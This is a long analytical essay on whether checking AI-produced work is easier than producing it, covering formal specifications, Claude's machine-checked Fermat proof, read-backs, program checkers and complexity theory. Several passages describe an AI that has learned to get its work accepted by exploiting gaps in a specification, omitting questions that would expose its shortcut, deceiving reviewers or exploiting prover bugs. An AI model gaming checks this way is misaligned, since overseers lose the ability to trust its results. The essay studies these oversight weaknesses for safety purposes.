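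Christiano had given his side in two discussions in 2022. One was about Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Wentworth's example was that anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will. Christiano replied that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that people often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also imagined asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone brings a pile so close to six inches that nobody can measure the difference, he can ask for a taller one. An overseer could likewise send back any answer that is hard to judge.

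The other discussion was about Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth argued that work in mathematics and physics is easy for people to evaluate because those fields already have robust formulations of their concepts, which alignment lacks. Christiano replied that such formulations are much easier to recognise than to invent. He added that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as hard as generation". If he is right, a person could judge a proposed definition they would never have thought of.

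Shah is right that household goods are poor evidence that specifying a task is as hard as doing it. Listing what one wants from a refrigerator is hard, but much easier than manufacturing one. The difference in effort matters less when nobody can do the work unaided, as with superhuman tasks. People then need to know whether their evaluation is reliable enough, and it may not be, even if it is easier than the work. Wentworth argues that if survival depends on even one property of an AI system that people can't check, they can't safely outsource the alignment of that system.

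Christiano's remedy of sending back doubtful answers has a related weakness in that it depends on knowing what matters in an answer. He can ask for a taller pile of sand because he knows that height matters. Another commenter objected that anyone can tell whether a chair is comfortable to sit in. Wentworth replied that the wrong combination of chair, desk and screen gives him a sore neck much later, and that he then has to work out why. Before his neck hurt, he would have had no reason to send the chair back.

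### Critical parts and partial specifications

The main reply to Dodds is that people don't need to specify everything. The parts of a system where errors do most damage, such as compilers and microkernels, are often ones people can specify, and a partial specification can rule out the worst failures in the rest. Dodds accepts much of this. He writes that most systems obey some formal specification for "some core functionality" and that what the system should do becomes unclear only outside that core. He also points out that almost none of the security-critical compilers and microkernels in use today are formally verified, so there is plenty of useful work that doesn't require specifying a browser.

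He treats an ordinary software test as a partial specification too, one that covers a single case and is useful straight away. A check in the compiler for the programming language Rust is a broader example. It guarantees that any program written in the safe part of the language has no memory errors, a common source of security holes, without anyone having to say what the program is for.

But a critical part can be hard to specify. PDF readers are critical because attackers build malformed documents to exploit them, yet SafeDocs ended without an accepted specification. A verified core also has to interact with other software. Livshits notes that even a perfectly verified cryptographic component must work with databases, caches and code that reads incoming data, often in several languages and from many suppliers.

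Partial specifications also become harder to improve as they approach completeness. Wayne, in *Using Formal Methods*, estimates that going from 95% correct to 99% takes a lot more work than going from 85% to 95%, and he recommends stopping before the extra work outweighs the benefit. That is sensible advice for ordinary software, but it is riskier when the prover is an AI that has learned to get its work accepted, because the missing 5% could let it pass a check without doing what people wanted.

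De Millo and colleagues also worried about what they called the Titanic effect: people who believe that a system can't fail remove its other safeguards, so a failure does more damage. They quoted the designers of the programming language Euclid, who had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A partial specification is safest when people remember what it leaves out and keep testing for it.

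### If proofs cost nothing

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back a few hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They thought this would never happen. If it did, they wrote, the programmer would know that the program was provably correct, but not how reliable or safe it was, or what it would do beyond its limits. AI has made producing such a proof automatically fairly realistic, and their objection doesn't depend on how hard the proof is to produce.

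Dodds's claim that most systems have no agreed specification would still hold if proofs took no effort to produce. A proof about PDF files would still need a definition of a PDF file. He expects that if proofs took little effort, people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want."

The claim that people learn what they want through use would also hold, although the learning might go faster. An AI that produced programs and proofs quickly could give a team several versions to try in a week, but it couldn't shorten the wait for a side effect that takes ten years to appear. And if a system might be dangerous to run, the overseers would want to avoid learning by trying it out.

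Proofs that took no effort to produce would do most to weaken the claim that a specification takes as much work as the product, because they would make specifications easier to write. While drafting access rules, for example, a team could ask whether a guest can ever delete a file and get back a proof or a counterexample. Writers could also choose whatever form is clearest to people, even a slow program, without worrying about how hard it would be to prove anything about it. For a familiar system, writing the specification might then take much less work than writing the program. But people would still have to state the requirements, such as all 3,000 of the French railway's pay rates.

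## The view that AI can write the verifier and people need only approve it

Perhaps an AI could write out the French railway's 3,000 pay rates in a formal language from its pay agreements, leaving the payroll office only to read and correct the draft. People who take this view can accept most of what the critics say about how hard specifications are to write. Their view depends only on Christiano's weaker claim that a good formulation is much easier to recognise than to invent.

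In the modest version, a person states the goal and the AI writes everything else, including any definitions and intermediate statements it needs. In the ambitious version, the AI drafts the goal too, and people approve it or answer questions about it.

### Why lemmas need no approval

A long formal proof consists mostly of lemmas, which are smaller theorems that help prove the main one, and the definitions those lemmas use. Anyone who relies only on the main theorem can ignore nearly all of it.

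Suppose the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n. An AI defines a number as "prime" if it is even, which is an absurd choice of name, and argues as follows:

1. If n or n + 1 is "prime", then n(n + 1) is even.
2. If n is not "prime", then n + 1 is "prime".
3. So n(n + 1), which equals n² + n, is always even.

The proof is correct, but a mathematician who read step 2 without looking up the proof's definition of "prime" would call it false, since neither 8 nor 9 is prime. If you replace "prime" with "even" throughout, every step is true. The goal doesn't contain the word "prime", so it means the same thing whatever the AI calls its concepts.

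Lemmas can be bad in other ways, and the kernel deals with those too. If a lemma is false, nobody can prove it, so anything that depends on it stays unproved. If a lemma is weaker than its name suggests, it may still be strong enough for the next step, and if it isn't, the kernel rejects that step. If a definition describes the wrong object, the lemmas about it are true statements about the wrong object, and they only help if they really do lead to the goal. (All of this takes the axioms and the kernel for granted.)

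The kernel does not check whether the definitions used in the goal match their names. If the goal had been "n² + n is 'prime'", with "prime" misdefined so that the claim could be proved, the kernel would still have accepted the proof, and a reader who trusted the word would have concluded that 12 is prime. So people have to read the goal and every definition it depends on.

Jireh Loreaux, a Lean user, made this point as a joke in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2023), with a few lines of code that look like a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Earlier in the file, Loreaux had redefined powers so that every power equals 1, so the code proves only that 1 + 1 is not 1. In a project with 500 files, the redefinition could be in any of them.

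### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The real theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed it around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete machine-checked proof, which Claude wrote in Lean.

The run lasted from 7 to 17 August. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, reports that people wrote the one-line goal and no other mathematics or Lean. They sometimes encouraged the agents or suggested what to work on next. Dozens of Claude agents wrote and proved the other statements, and checked each other's statements.

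| Part of the run | Size |
|---|---|
| Goal written by people | 1 line |
| Theorems in the final proof | 29,511 |
| Supporting lemmas inside the proof files | about 533,000 |
| Lean code | about 13 million lines |
| Text produced by the model | about 6 billion tokens |

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a platform that stores each statement separately from its proof. An agent can prove a statement by assuming several simpler ones, which then become open problems for other agents. On the evening of 17 August an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

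Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. They caught several false statements early but missed others. On the last day, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma, to which another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent found that it had approved a different false lemma because it had cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation. These mistakes could have wasted time, but they couldn't have made the final theorem false.

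Many of the true lemmas were narrower than their names imply. Anthropic quotes Claude's assessment that its versions of theorems by Mazur, Ribet, Wiles and others are restricted, and the project's documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general results. The main argument also works only when the exponent is a prime of at least 17, but this gap is harmless because other researchers had already formalised the theorem for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37.

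Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes that the statements the proof relies on are true, so the team rebuilt the whole proof as a single Lean project. Comparator, the tool Lean's manual recommends for untrusted proofs, confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib. This rules out Loreaux's trick, because the agents' definitions cannot affect the meaning of the reference file. The build also derives Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from Claude's, and a second kernel, written independently in Rust, accepted the entire proof.

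Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London with five years of funding to formalise the same theorem, responded on his blog on 4 September, in Xena's *FLT* (2026). He had compiled the code and run comparator on it, and reported that "it checks out". He thought mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about the theorem from it, since he was already 99.9% sure that the known proof was right, but he was impressed by the autoformalisation, the translation of informal mathematics into a formal language by AI. He expects that AI will soon formalise new research as it appears, and that this will expose papers whose proofs rely on results nobody has written down. He is continuing his own project because he also promised to add basic objects of number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide that lets people explore the modern proof.

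Buzzard also checked for cheating, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. People had recently found bugs in Lean that could let a false proof through, and an agent might have exploited one. He had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It flagged roughly 100 lines out of 13.4 million, by his count. He inspected those lines and found that they defined a harmless convenience.

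### Why this goal was easy to approve

A Lean version of the theorem quoted on Hacker News reads, without its name and proof:

`(x y z : ℕ+) (n : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) : x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

The Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is that, for positive natural numbers x, y and z and any natural number n greater than 2, xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. To understand it, a reader has to know what natural numbers, addition and powers are, and what "greater than" and "not equal" mean, all of which children learn at school. Anyone who doubts the definition of a power can use Lean to compute 2³. Mathematicians had also agreed for centuries on what the theorem means.

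Most of the proof concerns far less familiar objects. Wiles's main result was that a large class of elliptic curves, the semistable ones, are modular, which roughly means that each is linked to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. If the goal had been to prove that result, people would have had to approve definitions of "elliptic curve", "semistable" and "modular". Claude's proof defines the last two as properties of one chosen equation for a curve. That was enough for Fermat's Last Theorem, but a number theorist would have to decide whether it is enough for a theorem about elliptic curves.

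With that goal, much the same code would have needed much more human approval, which only specialists could have given. How much people have to read depends on the goal, and it can be tiny even when the proof is enormous. It can also grow later. Anyone who wants to use one of Claude's 29,511 theorems for another purpose has to read its statement and definitions first, because that theorem is now their goal. If AI systems build a long research programme on each other's results, people can skip the intermediate results only while nobody relies on their apparent meaning.

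### When the AI drafts the goal

Prove2Me also lets an AI write the goal. A person proposes a project, and an agent drafts its core in Lean: the main theorem, the definitions it needs, and some milestone lemmas that structure the proof. The person must confirm each statement in the core with a separate click, and a moderator reviews the project before it opens. Agents can then add any number of lemmas without human review.

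Chen and colleagues accept that this core needs human judgement. An AI-written statement can leave out a condition, depart from the original meaning, or be true only because its conditions can never hold, and agents can still prove it. They cite an audit that found only about 43% of proved statements faithful to the original.

Prove2Me uses a *read-back* to help people who can't read Lean. A second agent translates the Lean statement and its definitions into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper or textbook the statement came from. The person then compares the translation with the source text.

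One example comes from a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős about writing n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n) as a product of distinct numbers between n + 1 and M. The numbers from n + 1 to M multiply to M!/n!, so removing a set whose product is n! leaves a set whose product is M!/(n!)². The Lean statement is that a set with product n! exists exactly when a set with product M!/(n!)² does. The read-back makes explicit that the statement doesn't require the two sets to be related and that it allows n = 0. A person can then decide whether either detail matters.

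De Moura's worry about errors in AI summaries applies to read-backs too. Hiding the source partly addresses this, because an agent that doesn't know what the statement should say can't simply repeat it. But if both agents are copies of the same model, they may misunderstand a definition in the same way. The method also gives little protection against an AI that is trying to deceive its reviewers.

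### Specification by question and answer

A read-back has to be compared with an original, and for new software the only original may be a short description of what somebody wants. *SpecFirst* (2026) notes that research on software requirements has repeatedly found that written requirements leave out details, contain ambiguities and contradict one another. The standard remedy is to ask people questions.

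Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, built a system that automates the questioning. It works in five steps:

1. An AI agent reads the task description and the types of the program's inputs and output. It then lists the assumptions and the choices that the description leaves open.
2. It works out possible interpretations, such as different ways of handling unusual inputs, and selects questions to ask. The researchers allowed it up to three questions in one set of trials and up to ten in another.
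3. A developer answers each question in at most three sentences.
4. The agent writes a fuller description in ordinary language. This includes a precondition, which states what the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy.
5. A language model translates the new description into a Lean specification.

For the greatest common divisor, the agent could ask whether the answer may be negative, which would have exposed the error in the verifier that accepted −6. It could also ask what the answer should be for 0 and 0, since every whole number divides 0 and there is no largest common divisor. Someone who would never have thought of these cases could still settle them in a minute.

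The researchers tested the system on 189 programming tasks. A specification counted as correct if it compiled in Lean and passed the benchmark's checks on its meaning. The best combination, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 asking the questions and GPT-5.6 writing the Lean, produced correct specifications for 65.6% of the tasks. That was 12 more tasks than GPT-5.6 got right from the original descriptions. On the harder tasks, with up to ten questions, this pairing improved from 42.0% to 50.6%.

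Other combinations did worse with questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it produced fewer correct specifications than it did without them. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at writing specifications without help, but its results fell when the agent could ask up to ten questions. The largest losses were in the postconditions, which state what counts as a right answer. The clarified requirement still has to be translated correctly into Lean, and a longer description may give the translator more to get wrong.

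Claude Sonnet 4.6 also played the developer, so no people took part in the experiment. It could see the correct specification, a working program and the tests, so it could answer any sensible question authoritatively, which a real developer often couldn't. Even so, about a third of the specifications were wrong in the best case. When the agent could ask ten questions, it asked about seven on average, even though the programs were small and self-contained. A payroll system would raise far more questions, and some of the answers would depend on each other.

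### What approval requires of people

The first objection to the whole view is that approving a specification can fail for the same reasons as writing one. A reader who doesn't know about timing attacks, as in de Moura's encryption example, could neither write a requirement to prevent them nor notice that an AI's draft lacks one. Dodds's clients would have to answer the AI's questions about behaviour they had never considered, and they might guess. A polished draft could make an omission harder to spot, because the reader starts from the AI's list of requirements instead of making their own.

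Supporters can reply that the AI may know about timing attacks and can ask whether the running time should be allowed to depend on the key. This is an advantage over a person writing the specification alone. But the person then depends on the AI to ask the right questions, and an AI that has learned to get its work accepted might leave out the question whose answer would rule out its shortcut.

Approving the wrong goal is also more dangerous than letting through false lemmas, as Claude's reviewers did. The kernel would have rejected any proof of those lemmas, but it will accept a valid proof of a goal that people approved by mistake.

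So the view depends on reviewers who notice what is missing as well as what is wrong, and who know the subject well enough to work out what a definition implies in unusual cases. Their answers to borderline questions also have to match what they would want once they saw the results. They have to keep reading carefully even when nearly every draft is fine. A record that someone approved each statement doesn't show that they understood it.

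Careful readers are already scarce. The Next Web reports that Mathlib has around 3,000 proposed changes open, more than 600 of them in the active review queue, and that its maintainers don't currently accept reviews by AI. Mathlib's reviewers also judge code quality, so the backlog doesn't directly measure how long it takes to approve a specification. More reviewers would help with a backlog, but less with work beyond human ability, where even the best expert may not be able to tell what an AI's definition implies.

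## What complexity theory says about the cost of a checker

People who say that checking is easier than doing often cite complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. Leike took the formal version of his principle from it, and Christiano's claim that good formulations are easier to recognise than to invent sounds much like it. The theory supports a gap between finding an answer and checking one, but it measures the time and memory needed to run a checker, and people who oversee AI also have to design one.

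### A fixed relation

A search problem belongs to the class NP if a fast program can check a relation R(x, y), where x is the input and y is a proposed answer. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, and the same limit applies to the length of y. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition for yes-or-no questions, in which the answer for x is yes exactly when some y makes the checker accept. The class P contains the problems that a fast program can solve without being given y. If P and NP differ, for some relations a fast program can check answers that no fast program can find.

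One example is the Conway 99-graph problem, which asks for a network of 99 points in which any two linked points have exactly one neighbour in common and any two unlinked points have exactly two. Shu and colleagues describe the problem as still open, meaning that nobody has found such a network or shown that none exists. If someone proposed one, a program could check all 4,851 pairs of points in well under a second.

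A proposed network is easy to check because somebody has already written down the relation R. The definition of NP takes R as given, and the theory describes how the required computation grows as the inputs get longer. The theory ignores the length of R and the time somebody spent thinking of it, because both are constants. It therefore makes no distinction between an R that a student wrote in an afternoon and one that a research field took thirty years to agree on.

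The theory also doesn't help with a task that comes up only once. For any single input, a program that simply prints the right answer solves the problem quickly, even if nobody knows which program that is. If P and NP differ, they differ only over infinite families of inputs. Much of the research that people hope to hand to AI consists of single questions.

Wentworth's simpler objection was that NP is by definition a class of problems whose answers are easy to check. If P and NP differ, it follows only that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check.

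### A program that halts

His counterexample, the halting problem, lies outside NP: programs that halt are easy to write but impossible to recognise in general.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *The Legacy of Alan Turing* illustrate this with a marking problem. Students have to write a program that prints "Hello World!" and stops. One student submits a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and prints the greeting only if it finds one. If the hypothesis is true, the program runs forever and should fail. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was still unresolved in 2026, so the teaching assistant could not tell whether to pass the program.

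The main reply to Wentworth on the forum was to fail any student who doesn't show that their program halts. A student who honestly writes a halting program has a reason to think it halts, such as that it contains no loops, and can submit that reason with the program. If the reason is written as a formal proof, checking it is routine.

A commenter suggested a better example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but telling whether a given number is the product of exactly two primes seems to require factoring it, which is very hard. Here too, the person who made the number can supply the two primes as a proof, and checking it takes one multiplication and two quick primality tests.

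Another commenter argued that checking can never be harder than finding if people may choose any sound and complete proof system. In the worst case, the verifier ignores the proof and runs the prover's own method. This is true, but it doesn't help a verifier with far less computing power than the prover.

Wentworth also worried about adversaries. A checker has to work on every input, including those an opponent chose to fool it, and he thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano answered that overseers can use AI to look for flaws, because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. Another commenter objected that this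 helps only to confirm that a flaw exists, while people want to know that there are none.

An attack is a short proof that a program has a flaw. The claim that a program has no flaw is about every possible attack, and many researchers suspect that such claims don't always have short proofs. A verifier can check many more claims if it can question the prover. IP = PSPACE, a theorem Adi Shamir published in 1992, shows that a fast verifier that asks random questions can check a prover's claim about any yes-or-no problem that a program can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the program takes. This includes the claim that no attack up to a certain length works, as long as somebody has defined exactly what counts as an attack.

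So the replies deal with Wentworth's example, but that example concerns halting, which already has an exact definition. They don't make it easier to define a property such as "secure" or "useful for alignment".

### Checkers built from known facts

Manuel Blum proposed a more practical kind of verifier, the *program checker*, in the late 1980s, and *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) set out the theory. Given a program P that is supposed to compute a function f, the checker tests whether P's answer on a particular input is right. It may also run P on other inputs. Unlike a self-proving model, P offers no proof of its answers.

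*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's definition of a program checker. If the program P is right on every input, the checker must answer CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, where the user chooses k. If P is wrong on the input being checked, the checker must answer BUGGY with at least that probability.

Every computable function f has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program for f and compares its answer with that of P, the program being checked. Blum and Kannan exclude this checker by requiring a checker to be different from, and simpler than, any known program for f. In Kompella and Adleman's version, the checker's running time, apart from its calls to P, must be o(T), where T is the time needed to compute f. This running time must therefore become a vanishing fraction of T as the inputs grow, so the checker doesn't have time to compute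 f itself on large inputs.

UC Davis' *Lecture 10* describes a checker for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a table of numbers, and fast programs for multiplying two matrices are complicated enough to contain bugs. Suppose P has to multiply A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It returns a matrix S with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the last number should be 50. The checker picks a random vector r, say (1, 2), and computes:

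- Br = (5·1 + 6·2, 7·1 + 8·2) = (17, 23)
- A(Br) = (1·17 + 2·23, 3·17 + 4·23) = (63, 143)
- Sr = (19·1 + 22·2, 43·1 + 51·2) = (63, 145)

If S were the right product, Sr and A(Br) would be equal. They differ, so the checker outputs BUGGY. The vector (1, 0) would have missed the mistake, because it multiplies the wrong entry by 0. A vector with entries chosen at random from 0 and 1 misses a wrong product at most half the time, so the probability that twenty such vectors all miss it is less than one in a million.

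Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while checking the product with twenty vectors takes 60 million. The check needs fewer because (AB)r = A(Br), a law of algebra that the checker's designer has to know.

Kompella and Adleman's own checker is for modular exponentiation, which means raising a to the power b and taking the remainder after division by m. RSA encryption depends on this operation. The checker picks a random exponent f, runs P to compute aᶠ and aᵇ⁺ᶠ, and tests whether these results and P's answer for aᵇ satisfy the identity aᵇ·aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. If P is right on most exponents but wrong on b, this test will probably expose the error.

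But a program that always returned 1 would also satisfy the identity, since 1·1 = 1. The checker therefore tests the simplest cases directly, including a¹ = a, and then works up to larger exponents to confirm that P is right on most of them. Kompella and Adleman also describe a checker for a restricted version of the problem that needs only a fixed number of calls to P. Their proof that it works assumes an unproved hypothesis, roughly that a function which usually satisfies the identity must usually be an exponential.

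A programmer can write a standard method for modular exponentiation in about ten lines. The main checker takes about two pages, and the proof that it works takes about two more. The checker runs faster than the program, but it was harder to design.

An abstract for a research award on the grants website Grantome describes program verification as hard and presents program checking as easier, because designing a checker is "only as difficult as designing an algorithm" for the problem. For AI oversight, though, this is close to what the critics claim, because people want to check work they don't know how to do. Another abstract on Grantome proposes a single checker for many functions, but it needs a separate "advice string" for each function.

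Short checkers can be wrong too. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) examines a one-page checker from LEDA, a library of algorithms. The checker tests matchings, which pair linked points in a network so that no point belongs to two pairs. One of the researchers used to say that such checkers are simple enough for people to assume they are correct. When the researchers formalised this one, they discovered that it never checked whether the paired points were linked. The mistake was clear once they compared the checker with the definition of a matching, which they could take from any textbook.

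### What new verifiers cost in 2026

Shu and colleagues give some idea of what it takes to build verifiers with AI help. In their benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, AI agents act as provers on 100 test cases from 15 families of problems. The agent submits a single certificate in 36 cases and answers several rounds of questions in 40. The other 24 use existing checkers, including Lean.

The 40 interactive cases come from six families, each with its own protocol and soundness proof. In one family, the prover tries to show that two networks differ in more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles the names, and asks the prover which network it was. If the networks really differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If only the names differ, the shuffled copy contains no clue, and the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing right 24 times in a row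 is 1 in 2²⁴, or about 1 in 17 million.

That argument is useless for the *sum-check* family, in which the prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over a huge number of points. A prover with a false claim has to send a wrong polynomial in some round, and the verifier tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most 5 agree at no more than 5 points. With m rounds and p points to choose from, the soundness error is therefore at most 5m/p. The benchmark has at most 400 rounds and uses p = 2⁶¹ − 1, so the error is less than 1 in 2⁵⁰.

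An AI agent did most of the construction. It searched the literature, wrote the verifiers and reference solutions, and tested that the verifiers rejected invalid proofs. It was also instructed to prove completeness and soundness. The whole process took four or five days, including one or two days of human review, which is at most about an hour per family if one person reviewed during normal working days. The reviewers focused more on whether the automatic tests were valid and the cases made sense than on the details of the code, and a review of that kind could miss an omission like the one in LEDA.

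These figures are encouraging for people who want AI to write verifiers, but every problem in the benchmark already had an exact definition, and much of the mathematics was decades old. The certificate for one family of problems, finding the largest flow through a network, goes back to a 1956 paper, and the sum-check protocol was published in 1992. The four or five days went into implementing and testing known ideas. A new kind of task might need a new definition and a new protocol, and Shu and colleagues didn't measure how long it takes to develop them.

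The prover has to be much stronger than the verifier, but the people who design the verifier don't need to know the answer. Shu and colleagues propose adding open problems to a future version of the benchmark. An agent could try to prove that the Conway graph exists and, in a separate session, that it doesn't. Both verifiers would be sound, so if just one of them accepted, people would learn the answer with almost no chance of error.

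Strict protocols also reject some good work. In eight of the interactive cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the right method but failed for another reason. A better prover can't weaken a sound verifier, so improving the prover is safe in that respect. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI system may change how it proposes answers while the checker stays fixed, but replacing the checker "requires a separate soundness argument".

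### How short can a specification be?

A related branch of mathematics measures programs by their length instead of their running time. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(y|x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints y given x as input. K(R) is the length of the shortest program that checks the relation R. An elementary argument from these definitions alone connects K(y|x) and K(R).

Suppose R always reaches a verdict and accepts at least one output for x. The following procedure then finds an acceptable output:

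1. List all possible outputs, shortest first.
2. Run R(x, y) on each output y in turn.
3. Print the first one that R accepts, and stop.

A program for this procedure consists of R and a few fixed instructions. If y is the first output that R accepts, then

K(y|x) ≤ K(R) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for the length of the fixed instructions, which is the same for every R, x and y.

If a short specification accepts any output at all, it therefore accepts one with a short description. Suppose every output people would be happy with contains at least n bits of arbitrary detail, meaning that no program shorter than n bits can produce the output from x. Then any specification much shorter than n bits either accepts nothing or accepts something people wouldn't be happy with.

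A specification also never has to be much longer than the shortest description of any acceptable output, because R can accept only the output with that description. So, apart from the fixed instructions, the shortest adequate specification is as long as that description.

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, but "the first proof of this statement that Lean's kernel accepts" is a short and complete description of a proof. It uses only the one-line statement, the definitions behind it, and the kernel, which is the same for every theorem. It probably describes a different proof from Claude's, but any proof would do. Nobody could find a proof by checking every possible text in order, since there are more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 letters alone. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a theorem can be short to specify and still extremely hard to prove.

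A web browser, one of Dodds's examples of something nobody can specify, contains much more arbitrary detail. For example, web pages can use a colour called "tomato", which browsers by convention show with red at 255, green at 99 and blue at 71, on scales from 0 to 255. Nobody could work out these numbers from the word "tomato". They take up 24 bits, so a hundred equally arbitrary colours would need 2,400 bits. A specification that left out the numbers would accept a browser that showed tomato as blue. Browsers follow a huge number of such conventions, including rules for displaying faulty pages, and a full specification has to include all of them.

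Some of this detail may already exist in x. If x includes a table of colours, the specification can refer to it, and it could likewise refer to the French railway's pay agreements for the 3,000 pay rates. People can also decide that some details don't matter. The specification needs fewer bits if any shade of red will do for tomato. It needs very few if the only requirement is that a browser has no memory errors, but a program that does nothing would also meet that requirement.

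The bound doesn't measure human effort. Copying 3,000 pay rates, for example, makes a specification long but takes little thought. A specification can also satisfy the bound and still be inadequate. If someone swaps red's number with blue's, the specification stays the same length, but it assigns blue to tomato.

The bound also doesn't measure how easily a prover could find a bad output that the specification accepts. Some bad outputs have short descriptions but would take longer than the age of the universe to find. Others are obvious, like the access-control function that denies every request, and an AI that has learned to get its work accepted is more likely to find those.

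### When nobody knows the right answer

Software testers had a version of this problem long before AI. To test a program, they need an *oracle*, a way to tell whether an output is right. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no practical oracle, sometimes because people wrote them to find an answer they didn't know. She called such programs "non-testable".

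Testers can still look for outputs that must be wrong. In *metamorphic testing*, they run the program on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related in the right way. For example, a search for hotels in Paris with a pool shouldn't return more hotels than a search for all hotels in Paris. The tester can check this without knowing which hotels are in Paris. Kompella and Adleman's identity for powers works similarly.

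Partial checks are also useful when a full check is possible but too slow. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) suggests checking a complicated sorting program by testing that the output is in order and has as many items as the input. This test would miss some errors, such as the output 1, 1, 1 for the input 3, 1, 2. Checking that the output contains exactly the same items would take too long, but the checker can turn each item into a number with a hash function and combine the numbers in a way that doesn't depend on their order. If the two lists give different results, the output is wrong.

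These tests are good at catching accidental errors, because a bug rarely produces errors that are consistent with each other. They are weaker against a prover that knows the tests. A hotel search that never returned any hotels would pass the Paris test, and a prover that knew the hash function could search for a wrong list that gives the same result as the right one.

A metamorphic test becomes a sound verifier only if somebody proves that a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. Kompella and Adleman could prove this because mathematicians have an exact definition of a power. For Leike's drug with unknown long-term side effects, researchers could check that the predicted harm doesn't fall when the dose doubles, but a model that predicted no harm at any dose would pass.

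## How much people had to read to accept the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note rather than a paper, along with 175,187 Lean files, called modules, which contain about 17 million lines of code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the files contain no comments. In the note, quoted in Mint, Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before, so outsiders had some reason not to take an employee's word for it.

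The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result a day later, although no one had read the proof. People did need to read the one-line statement and know enough mathematics to tell that it expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

### One line of Lean

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, whose inputs are complex numbers. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and a is its real part. When the real part of s is greater than 1,

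ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Elsewhere the series has no finite sum, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend ζ to every other complex number except 1. Riemann conjectured that the extended function is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part 1/2. Mathlib's version is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
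```

The first line gives a name to a proposition without claiming that it is true. In the second, `∀ (s : ℂ)` means "for every complex number s", and the next three brackets are conditions on s:

- `riemannZeta s = 0`: s is a zero of the function.
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`: s is not −2, −4, −6 or any other negative even number. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the formula needs n + 1 to start at −2.
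- `s ≠ 1`: at 1 the series becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so ζ has no value there. A Lean function must return something for every input, so Mathlib's ζ does have a value at 1, and this condition tells the reader to ignore it.

The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, is that the real part of s is one half. Even the fraction could have had the wrong value, because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2 would equal 0. Here it equals one half because the real part of s is a real number and both sides of an equation must have the same type.

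### A condition too few or too many

Without the second condition, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not 1/2. Nobody could have proved it, so the mistake would only have wasted time.

Adding a condition is more dangerous. Someone who remembered that the series converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1 might add `1 < s.re` to be careful. But ζ is known to have no zeros in that region, so no s would meet all the conditions. The statement would then be vacuously true and have a short proof.

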